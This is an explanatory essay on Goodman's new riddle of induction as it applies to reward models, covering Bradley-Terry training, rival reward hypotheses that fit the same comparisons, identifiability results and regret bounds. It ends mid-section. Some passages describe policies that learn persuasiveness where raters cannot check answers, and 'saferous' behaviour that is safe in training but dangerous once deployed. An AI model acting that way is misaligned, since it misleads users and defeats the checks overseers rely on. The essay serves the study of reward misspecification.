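# Grue-like reward hypotheses: Goodman's new riddle of induction in reward modeling

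## Reward models and Goodman's new riddle of induction

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output, usually a language model's response. Developers train it on records of which of two responses a person preferred, then use it to score responses that nobody has judged. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the new riddle of induction, a problem in the philosophy of science, in the 1940s and 1950s. It concerns generalizations that agree about everything anyone has observed but disagree about the rest. Goodman's example uses an invented colour word, "grue".

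Goodman's riddle applies to reward models because many scoring rules fit any finite set of human judgements, and some of those rules rank a new response highest while others rank it lowest. Training still produces one network with one set of scores, so something besides the judgements must determine which rule the network follows.

### How developers make and use a reward model

Training starts with a rater, who reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. Together these make one labelled comparison. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the data more generally as a set of triples (h, h′, y), where h and h′ are two stretches of behaviour and y is 1 if the human chose h and 0 if the human chose h′. A reward learning algorithm takes this set as input and returns a reward function. The labelled distribution consists of the kinds of prompts and responses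 used in the comparisons.

The network usually begins as a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that produces a single number. That number is the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x, written r(y) when the prompt stays the same.

Raters supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a formula that connects them. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

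P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. The loss on a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.127 if the rater preferred y₁ and 2.127 if the rater preferred y₂. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

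The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 points to every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The size of the gap reflects agreement among raters. If 88 raters in 100 prefer y₁, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 2. If all 100 prefer it, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more (the loss at a gap of 4 is 0.018). *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* also describes a noiseless version, in which every choice perfectly reflects the human's preference and an indifferent human picks at random, but calls this version perhaps idealized.

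Once trained, the reward model scores the outputs of a policy, the model that developers want to improve. The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can wreck the policy's language in pursuit of a few more points, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The quantity to maximize is

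E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under the reference policy π_ref. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Suppose β is 0.1 and every response the policy writes is 100 times as probable under π as under π_ref. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46 points, so a gain of half a point in average score outweighs it.

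Both procedures move outputs away from the labelled distribution. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of response once in a thousand tries, so raters will have seen few examples of it, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-100 selection then selects that kind of response 9.5 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 selection does so 63 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further. The policy that exactly maximizes the formula above gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its competitor by e^10, or about 22,000.

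Responses that were rare or absent in the labelled distribution (off-distribution responses) can in this way become the policy's normal output. Both procedures reward a high-scoring response whether its score reflects real merit or a mistake by the reward model. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but it doesn't measure whether the reward model scores the resulting policy's responses correctly.

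In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Most advice, essays and conversation can't be checked this way, so it matters how a reward model scores responses unlike any that raters compared.

### Green and grue

Goodman published an early version of the riddle in 1946, with V-E Day as its dividing date, and the famous one in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in the mid-1950s. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before a certain time t is green. (Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, points out that this is an unlucky example, since "emerald" means "green beryl", and then keeps it for the sake of tradition, as everyone does.) Goodman now introduces a new predicate:

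- A thing is grue if and only if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue.
- A thing is bleen if and only if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green.

A stone doesn't have to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, those examined before t have always been green, and the rest have always been blue. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) paraphrases the definition as "green before time t or blue after time t", which sounds as if a stone turns blue at t. Goodman had already complained of this common misunderstanding. The precise definition is also the useful one for reward models, because there too the division is between items that someone has examined and items that nobody has.

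A green emerald examined before t supports "all emeralds are green" because it is an instance of that generalization. It is also grue, since it is green and was examined before t, so it is just as much an instance of "all emeralds are grue". The same is true of every green emerald examined before t. But "all emeralds are green" implies that the first emerald someone digs up after t is green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it is blue.

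Bayes' rule makes "just as much" exact. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. Both hypotheses imply that an emerald examined before t will be green, so both assign that observation a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore 1 for every such emerald, and the odds don't change. Someone who finds green a million times more probable than grue after examining a thousand emeralds must have found it a million times more probable before examining any.

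Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to things examined up to t if they are green and to all other things if they are round. Every green emerald examined so far also supports "all emeralds are grund" and therefore the conclusion that the remaining emeralds are round. With a suitable definition, the same thousand stones support any claim about the unexamined ones.

### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

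Most people at first think grue is a cheat because its definition contains a date and an "or", whereas green is just a colour. Goodman's reply depends on a symmetry that is easiest to see with all four cases laid out.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

The top row gives a definition of green: a thing is green if and only if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. The bottom row does the same for blue. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" would be the contrived term, because its definition mentions a time, and "all emeralds are green" would mean that emeralds examined before t are grue and all others are bleen. Whether a definition mentions a time therefore depends on which words the speaker started with. Scott Aaronson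 notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that an appeal to simplicity has the same problem if simplicity means a short description, since what counts as short depends on the language.

Philosophers have looked for a difference between green and grue that would justify preferring green in induction. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that induction works with purely qualitative properties, those expressible without naming any particular individual or position. Goodman's symmetry is a problem for this answer, because which properties count as purely qualitative seems to depend on the basic vocabulary. Richard Swinburne looked instead at how people apply the words. A person can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but must know whether t has passed to tell that it is grue. This difference would remain however speakers of grue defined green.

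Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, argues that the symmetry between grue and green is perfect only in a contrived world with hardly any other facts, or if someone rewrites all of science in grue-like terms. Ordinarily, other facts separate the two descriptions, and an account of induction may use those facts. On Norton's view, Goodman's argument defeats only accounts that cannot do so, such as the rule that infers "every F is G" from "every F so far has been G" for any F and G.

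That seems right, but it does not resolve the part of the riddle that matters for reward models. The instances alone do not favour green over grue, so any reason to favour green must come from elsewhere.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's

David Hume's older problem of induction is how to justify expecting observed patterns to continue. Logic alone cannot justify it, since a break in the pattern involves no contradiction. Past success cannot either, because relying on it already assumes that patterns continue. Roberts compares this with Goodman's problem, which is that any set of observations contains indefinitely many patterns, and they cannot all continue. Even someone with a complete answer to Hume would still need a justified way of choosing which patterns to expect to continue.

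According to Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), Goodman accepts that no argument shows that an inductive statement will probably hold in the future. He asks instead why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others supported by the same evidence.

The difference between Hume's problem and Goodman's also applies to human raters. Suppose someone proved that raters' tastes will never change and that raters never make mistakes. This would remove a worry like Hume's, since the pattern in their judgements would be sure to continue, but we still wouldn't know which pattern it is. A rater who has always preferred the response that was both longer and more accurate might care about length or accuracy, and would be perfectly consistent either way.

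Goodman called the property that green has and grue lacks projectibility. A predicate or hypothesis is projectible if its observed instances support it for unobserved cases. For example, the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that the next piece will, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is not evidence that the man beside him is. Buckner notes that the word only names the solution until someone can say what makes a predicate projectible. Goodman proposed that projectibility depends on entrenchment, which is how often people have used a predicate, or another that applies to the same things, in past predictions. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" never, so when the two conflict and the evidence is equal, Goodman's rule favors green. The choice then depends on past practice, which did not trouble Goodman, who thought that even the rules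 of deduction are justified by their agreement with the deductive inferences people accept. Buckner calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because past practice may reflect historical accident. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that evolution shaped human perception to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so the entrenched predicates are at least not random. Roberts instead wants a solution that does not use projectibility and treats all predicates equally.

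### From emeralds to outputs

In reward modeling, outputs correspond to Goodman's emeralds, scores to colours, and "compared by a rater" to "examined before t". "All emeralds are green" corresponds to the intended reward, the scoring rule that the designers want, supposing that there is one for the cases in question. "All emeralds are grue" corresponds to a grue-like reward hypothesis, a scoring rule that fits the labelled comparisons as well as the intended reward does but ranks some other outputs differently. If such a rule gives every compared response the same score as the intended reward does, it also gives exactly the same score gaps, Bradley–Terry probabilities and loss on those comparisons.

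The analogy between the two problems is good but imperfect, and the differences mostly make the designer's problem harder. Beliefs about the colour of emeralds don't affect which emeralds are found later, but a reward model does affect which outputs are produced later, because selection and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring outputs. If a grue-like rule gives very high scores to some unusual kind of output on which it was never tested, the policy will tend to produce that kind of output.

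Raters also choose between two responses without seeing a score, so the "colour" in the data is always a relation between two items. A rival rule can also be an ordinary idea, unlike "grue". For example, in a dataset where the better answers happened to be longer, "longer responses are better" might fit as well as the rule the designers intended.

Reward modeling differs from Goodman's case in a way that helps the designer, because a reward model normally reads only the prompt and the response, and the text of a response does not reveal whether a rater once compared it. To follow the literal grue rule, a network would have to memorize the compared responses or rely on some visible sign of them, such as a topic or length that occurs only in the labelled data. This is a practical counterpart to Swinburne's point about needing to know the date, but a weak one, because such signs are common.

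Philosophers and computer scientists have connected grue with machine learning, mostly without considering reward models. Buckner credits Paul Thagard (1990) and Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni (2012) with recognizing that machine learning bears on these questions about induction. Aaronson concludes in a 2011 essay that computational complexity does not solve the riddle but adds a useful insight, because one can ask how the size of a hypothesis grows with the size of the learning problem.

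Davor Lauc made a more formal connection in 2018 and extended it in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* (Lauc, 2020), which argues that the no-free-lunch theorems formalize Goodman's riddle. Those theorems state, roughly, that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged over every possible pattern the world might contain. An algorithm that does better than another on the patterns that actually occur must therefore favour some patterns over others before it sees the data, which is usually called inductive bias. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists what implicit preference the training algorithm imposes as one of the questions that organize the field.

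Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe the traditional preference for simple patterns as learning theory's answer to Goodman, but they also show how it goes wrong. In twenty years of hiring records from a workplace biased against women, the simplest pattern is that women perform worse. They also cite a classifier that appeared to recognize criminals from portraits with high accuracy, until a rebuttal found that it was sorting the faces by whether they frowned. In both cases the simple generalization is the bad one, which reverses the roles of green and grue in Goodman's example.

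Buckner argues that some predicates may be projectible even though no human would find them natural. The evidence comes from image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on pictures altered in this way. The networks classified ordinary new pictures well, so the features they had learned, though invisible to people, predicted the labels. This was evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that the networks had memorized noise. If Buckner is right, a network's generalizations can differ from ours without being mistaken, and designers can't fully rely on their own sense of what is grue-like.

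*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts Goodman's riddle to AI safety with the word "saferous", meaning "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once the system is in use. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so training for safe behaviour could equally be training for saferous behaviour. The example has the same structure as a grue-like reward hypothesis, although it concerns an AI system's behaviour rather than a reward model's scores.

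The LessWrong post *divergent preferences and meta preferences* applies grue to reward functions themselves. It considers an AI whose action A changes what a person will later want. After A the person acts on one reward function, R_A, and without A on another, R_¬A. One can always insist that the person had a single reward all along,

R = I_A · R_A + (1 − I_A) · R_¬A,

where I_A is 1 if the AI does A and 0 if it does not. The post compares this pieced-together reward to grue and bleen and holds that logic alone cannot separate it from a more natural one, although considerations of learning and computational complexity can. It then adds a complication that emeralds lack. Multiply the second half of the formula by any positive number μ, and the predictions about the person's behaviour stay exactly the same, because the person only ever acts under one half or the other. An AI that maximizes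 the result, however, may choose or avoid A depending on μ, a weight that no observation of the person has fixed.

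## When two reward hypotheses fit the same comparisons

Write r for the intended reward and r′ for a rival scoring rule. The rival is a grue-like reward hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. On every comparison that the labelled distribution can produce, r′ gives the same score gap as r and therefore has the same loss.
2. For some other prompt x and pair of responses y₁ and y₂, r scores y₁ higher and r′ scores y₂ higher.

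Condition 1 covers every comparison the labelled distribution can produce, not just those that developers collected. Suppose a rule matches r on ten thousand collected comparisons and scores everything else at random. It fits the data perfectly, but a few dozen new comparisons from the same distribution would show that it differs from r. A grue-like hypothesis matches r on all such comparisons, so collecting more of them would not reveal the difference.

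Equal loss is almost enough for condition 1, but two rules could make different mistakes and still have the same loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, over the pairs that the labelled distribution produces. In the ideal case where raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from r, that divergence is zero under r, so any rule with the same expected loss must predict the same probabilities on those pairs. The result guarantees nothing about other pairs, even for a reward model that minimizes the loss perfectly on unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that Bradley–Terry training identifies reward differences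 "only on the covered comparison support".

### Gated rivals

The easiest grue-like hypotheses to write down contain an explicit condition. Let S be the labelled region, meaning the set of prompt–response pairs that occur in the labelled distribution. A gated rival has the form

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) if (x, y) lies in S, and q(x, y) otherwise.

Raters only compare members of S with each other, so r′ and r give the same reward difference for every labelled comparison, whatever q is. Condition 2 holds if q reverses at least one ranking outside S.

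*Law without law* (2017), a physics paper, gives a clear example of Goodman's riddle. It takes a yes-or-no test f on a string of bits, such as whether the last bit is 1, and defines f′, which agrees with f on strings of up to N bits and gives the opposite answer on longer ones. Similarly, a reward hypothesis r′ could equal r on responses of up to 2,000 words and −r on longer ones. In the paper, the string keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds N bits and the two tests give different answers. But if raters never see a response of more than 2,000 words, their comparisons fit r and r′ equally well.

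Training is unlikely to find a rule as arbitrary as a flip at 2,000 words. The Alignment Forum post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a more worrying case. An AI system learns to answer questions from a training set containing only questions that humans can answer reliably. It can score well by answering honestly or by predicting what a human would say, but the second policy goes wrong on questions that no human could have answered. The post is about policies, but the same ambiguity exists for reward models. Let r score accuracy everywhere, and let r′ score accuracy where raters can check it and persuasiveness where they can't.

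| | Accuracy of the two responses | Persuasiveness | P(first preferred) under r | P(first preferred) under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that raters can check | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pair that nobody can check | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

Both rows have the same features. On the checked pair, both rules have a gap of 2, so their losses are equal. On the unchecked pair, r′ has a gap of −3, so its probability drops to σ(−3), or about 0.05.

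Real labelled distributions don't have sharp boundaries, so a rival that meets condition 1 exactly is an idealization. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 is of the unchecked kind and an expert happens to label it correctly. The loss on that comparison is 3.05 under r′ and 0.13 under r, so the average loss is about 0.0003 higher under r′, a difference too small to notice on a training curve.

### Correlated features, and why they are gated rivals too

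Most of the rival hypotheses that worry practitioners are unconditional. A correlated-feature rival scores one ordinary feature that happened to track the intended reward in the labelled data. Length is the feature most often suspected, and Zhao gives it as an example of a useful predictor of preference that a reward model may learn.

"Score length" can be rewritten as "score accuracy inside S and something else outside", even though the two rules look nothing alike. If length fits as well as the accuracy score r, both give the same difference in score on every labelled comparison. If a chain of comparisons also connects all the labelled responses to any given prompt, length and r differ inside S by at most a constant for each prompt. Let q be length minus that constant. Then the rule "r inside S, q outside" ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt exactly as length does.

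The accuracy-and-persuasiveness rule above sounds contrived because its definition mentions what raters can check, but we can just as easily describe it with a single, fairly natural feature, "how right the response looks to a careful rater". Accuracy convinces a careful rater who can check the response, and persuasiveness convinces one who can't, so this feature gives the same scores without mentioning what raters can check. Goodman's symmetry carries over in full. If c is accuracy inside S and persuasiveness outside it, and d is the reverse, then plain accuracy is "c inside S, d outside", and someone who started from c and d would think accuracy was the contrived rule.

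Gated and correlated-feature rivals differ in how people describe them and in how easily a learner finds them, but the loss reflects neither difference. A network can compute length with a very simple circuit, while a sign flip at an arbitrary word count requires a more complex one.

A reward model can also blend the two. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a misspecified reward as a weighted sum, which in the notation used here is

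α · r(x, y) + (1 − α) · f(x, y),

where f is a spurious feature and α, between 0 and 1, measures alignment. If f equals r throughout the labelled data, the sum equals r there for every α, so the comparisons contain no information about α. Take a new pair with intended rewards (2, 0) and feature scores (0, 3). The blend scores the first response 2α and the second 3(1 − α), so it ranks them correctly only if α is above 0.6. The paper also constructs a case in which optimizing such a reward lowers the share of outputs that people would accept, even though the reward looked predictive in training.

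Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what the designers want. In photographs, birds mostly appear in nature and cars in cities, so an image classifier can do well by looking at the background. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give this example in *Predicting is not Understanding* and point out that the advice it suggests, to rely on shape and ignore colour and texture, would be wrong for traffic signs or some medical images.

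### Ambiguity that does no harm

Many rewards that fit the same comparisons are interchangeable, and a definition that counted them all as rivals would be useless. Condition 2 excludes the simplest case, in which a constant is added to the reward of every response to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt: r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards fit the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. That policy weights each response by its reference probability times e^(r/β), so adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

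Even this ambiguity causes problems for some uses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median of their scores, which is unreliable if each model adds its own constant to its scores. Suppose three models score two responses (11, 10), (−9, −10) and (0, 1). Two of the three prefer the first response, but the median score is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

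The other standard case needs rewards that arrive step by step. Write R(s, a, s′) for the reward when an agent in state s takes action a and lands in state s′. The return of a trajectory (a whole run of behaviour) is the sum of these rewards, with each later step multiplied by a further factor of γ, the discount rate. Potential shaping chooses any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward with

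R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot goes from its dock through a hallway to a kitchen, with γ at 0.9 and Φ equal to 5 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, to the reward for the step into the hallway and subtracts 5 from the reward for the step out. Discounting reduces that 5 to 4.5, so the return doesn't change. In general, shaping changes the return of a complete trajectory by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its starting state, so it doesn't change how trajectories from the same start rank. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports that any other additive change will, for some reward and some environment, produce a reward that has no optimal policy in common with the original.

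In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish harmless from harmful ambiguity in a neighbouring field, where the learner infers a reward by watching an agent behave. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every possible environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), just as a price in dollars is equivalent to one in cents. They call this ambiguity representational and argue that it is superficial. They use "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where the rewards really do differ but the observed behaviour failed to separate them, which is the kind of ambiguity that grue-like hypotheses create.

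### Noise, overfitting and disagreement

A reward model can also score new outputs badly for reasons that have nothing to do with grue.

If raters click the wrong button at random 5% of the time, the errors obscure the gaps, but collecting more ratings averages them out, which it can't do for systematic errors. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that if humans err predictably, a model that predicts human answers gets a lower loss than one that answers correctly. Such a rival fails condition 1 because it fits the data better than the intended reward does. It is worse than a grue-like hypothesis because training favours it over the intended reward.

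Overfitting shows up as a gap between the loss on training comparisons and the loss on held-out ones. Rival grue-like hypotheses produce no such gap, so Teney and colleagues include validation performance in their definition of underspecification. They take the largest set of models in a class that all have low training and validation loss yet almost always disagree off-distribution, and measure underspecification by the share of the class that this set makes up. They distinguish this from predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree on ordinary inputs. Zhao warns of a related problem, in which high held-out accuracy hides systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts or a minority of raters. If the labelled data include the subgroup, though, developers can find the failure by breaking the accuracy down by subgroup.

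Disagreement among raters creates a real identification problem, but it arises inside the labelled region. In one hypothetical population, half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, yet the compromise response, which nobody ranks last, is B in the first and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

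*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that give each response both an average reward and a spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes collecting two extra judgements per response, on whether its worth exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The probabilities of a yes give two equations, which determine the average and the spread. However, the proof applies only on the support of the prompt–response distribution. The extra judgements remove ambiguities about the responses that people judge, but they don't rule out a gated rival that differs only elsewhere.

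### What unlimited comparisons would identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) provides a general way to decide whether an ambiguity matters. It treats a data source as a function f that maps the true reward to everything a learner could observe with unlimited data. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups make up the source's invariance partition. Every reward in a group fits the data equally well, so the learner might end up with any of them.

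They also treat the application as a function, g, that takes a reward and returns the thing the designer wants, such as an optimal policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the source if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Rewards that fit the data equally well must lead to the same result. The per-prompt constant meets this condition when g returns the best policy, but not when g returns the median of several models.

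Skalse and colleagues then work out the partition for different kinds of comparison. If raters compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments (short stretches of behaviour) infinitely many times, with Bradley–Terry noise, the data determine the reward of every transition except those that cannot occur in the environment. If raters see only complete trajectories from the environment's starting states, the data do not determine the rewards of transitions that no such trajectory can reach, and they cannot rule out potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state.

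Noiseless comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. A perfect rater's choices reveal only the order of the returns, while the choices of a rater who errs more often when two returns are close also reveal how far apart they are. Suppose three outcomes have returns 0, 1 and 10. The noisy rater prefers the best outcome to the middle one 9,999 times in 10,000, but would do so only 73 per cent of the time if the returns were 0, 1 and 2. A gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best outcome, and the worst one otherwise, is worth 2 with the first set of returns and 0.4 with the second, so it beats getting the middle outcome for certain only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues caution that what noisy comparisons reveal depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real raters may err because they are tired, and then their error rates are poor evidence of the size of the gap.

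According to these results, almost no harmful ambiguity remains when the comparisons have full coverage and the right noise. But no labelling budget covers every possible response to every possible prompt, and the reward for any uncovered response is as unconstrained as the reward for an impossible transition.

Coverage also depends on which responses the comparisons connect. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3, even if nobody compared A with C directly. Without such a chain of comparisons, a rival hypothesis can fit the data and still rank responses inside S differently from r. Suppose raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. Adding 10 points to the score of every long answer changes no gap in the data, but best-of-n selection then returns a long answer whenever the candidates include one. This rival meets the definition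 of a grue-like hypothesis, even though it agrees with r on the order of any two short answers and any two long answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject areas, that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

A neural network doesn't learn a separate score for each response, so training on a comparison of two responses also affects its scores for others with similar features. Pukdee and colleagues capture this with a connectivity degree. Each scoring rule in the class the network can represent assigns a gap between the scores of the two responses in a comparison. For two rules f and g, they average the squared difference between the rules' gaps over the training comparisons, then divide by the variance of f − g on the test distribution. The connectivity degree is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of rules, and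 their bound on the reward model's error is proportional to its inverse. If the class contains both r and a gated rival that differs from it on the test distribution, the two rules agree on every training comparison, so the ratio is zero and the bound is infinite. A bound of this form is therefore useful only if the class already excludes gated rivals.

One way to get such a class is to make it small. Pukdee and colleagues trained only a linear scoring layer on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all four reward models on prompts from one of these, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82 per cent accuracy. Of the other three datasets, SHP had by far the highest connectivity to the test set and gave 78 per cent, while two safety-focused datasets gave 74 and 75 per cent. The pattern supports the theory, but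 the study covered only four datasets, the less connected of the two safety datasets did slightly better than the other, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

### When the environment changes

Ambiguity in a learned reward can be harmless in the training environment but harmful in another. The clearest case is a transition that was impossible in training. If a door was always locked, no comparison shows the robot going through it, so the reward for doing so can be anything. That reward doesn't affect which policies are optimal in that building, but in a building where the door opens, it may make the robot rush through or refuse to go near it. Skalse and colleagues describe a version of Goodman's problem when they remark that if the reachable states differ greatly between two environments, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning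 algorithm's inductive bias.

Smaller changes can do equal damage to rewards that a learner infers from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 + t for A and 1 − t for B average 1 whatever t is, so an agent who cares only about averages behaves the same way for every t. If the probability of A rises to 0.51, the average becomes 1 + 0.02t, which is 3 when t is 100 and −1 when t is −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any data source that can't distinguish rewards with the same averages. Whatever expected values one chooses for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward that fits the data produces them. Comparisons of recorded trajectories can distinguish such rewards, because the rater sees which outcome occurred.

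Potential shaping can also become harmful when the discount rate changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a source gives the same data with or without shaping at one discount rate, the reward learned from it may not have the right optimal policies at another, however close the two rates are. In the hallway example, the bonus of 4.5 cancels the later penalty of 5 when γ is 0.9, because the penalty is discounted to 4.5. If someone reuses the shaped reward with γ at 0.8, the penalty is discounted to 4, and the detour through the hallway gains 0.5 from shaping alone. If Φ is 500 instead of 5, it gains 50.

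Deliberately changing the environment can also resolve the ambiguity, at least for demonstrations. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can freely choose the environment's dynamics needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to remove all experimental unidentifiability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that watching two agents with the same reward but suitably different discount rates or dynamics narrows the possible rewards. The equivalent in reward modeling is to have raters compare new kinds of response. This can separate quality from length, since a rater can compare a short good answer with a long bad one, but it does not work when the hypotheses differ only on responses the rater cannot check.

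### Three tests for a hard case

In practice, a developer starts with an observation, such as that a reward model seems to score long answers higher, rather than with two formulas. Three tests help determine whether this is a grue-like hypothesis or an ordinary defect.

More data of the same kind can separate the two hypotheses only if the better answer is sometimes the shorter one. If it is shorter in 2 per cent of labelled pairs, 5,000 comparisons contain about 100 pairs that distinguish quality from length, and a larger dataset will contain more. A reward model that still rewards length in that case is undertrained or badly fitted. If the better answer is always longer, another million comparisons from the same source won't help, and somebody has to build pairs in which it isn't.

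**Does the optimized policy change?** If the policy can give only the two responses in the table's unchecked pair, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 1, then the optimal policy gives the accurate response 88 per cent of the time under r and 5 per cent under r′. A rival hypothesis that only swaps the ranking of two terrible answers makes no difference to best-of-n selection if the candidates include a good one. A hypothesis that rewards 5,000-word answers is harmless in a system that cuts responses off at 200 words. Without that limit, its effect depends on how hard the developer optimizes, and may stay hidden at n = 4 but appear at n = 1,000.

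The intended reward r may not rank the two outputs at all. A factual question has a right answer even if no rater can find it, so r scores one response higher and r′ can be wrong. But there may be no intended ranking of two funeral speeches in a style that none of the designers has ever thought about. If there is none, Condition 2 fails, because it requires r to score one response higher. The two rules that fit the comparisons still disagree, and the policy may still depend on which one training produces, but neither rule departs from what the designers wanted.

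## What low error on labelled comparisons guarantees

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on comparisons held out of training, but a model with low error can still produce a bad policy. In a LessWrong summary of their ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) explain when low error rules this out. A small enough error always does if the data cover every case, but in most realistic settings the required error is too small to achieve.

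### Regret and safe data

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one. Write J(π) for the average return of policy π under the intended reward r. Then

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

so the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. If the best policy averages 10 points and the worst averages 0, a policy that averages 9 has a regret of 0.1.

The error of a learned reward r̂ is the average of |r̂ − r| over the labelled distribution D, divided by the range of r (its highest value minus its lowest). Fluri and colleagues call it error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error but a policy that is optimal for it has high regret. For an allowed error ε and a tolerated regret L, D is safe if, for every possible reward function r̂ with error at most ε, every policy that is optimal for r̂ has regret below L. Otherwise, D is unsafe.

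This error is measured on scores, but developers train on choices. Fluri and colleagues show that when this error is small, many common training objectives must also be small, so their counterexamples also fit labelled comparisons.

### When the data cover every case

The positive theorem assumes that D gives every case a nonzero probability. Then, for any tolerated regret above zero, some ε makes D safe. The average error is the sum of each case's error multiplied by its probability, so as the average approaches zero, every case's error does too, until r̂ is close enough to r to have the same optimal policies.

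Fluri and colleagues also prove how small an error is enough:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of r) · min D · L.

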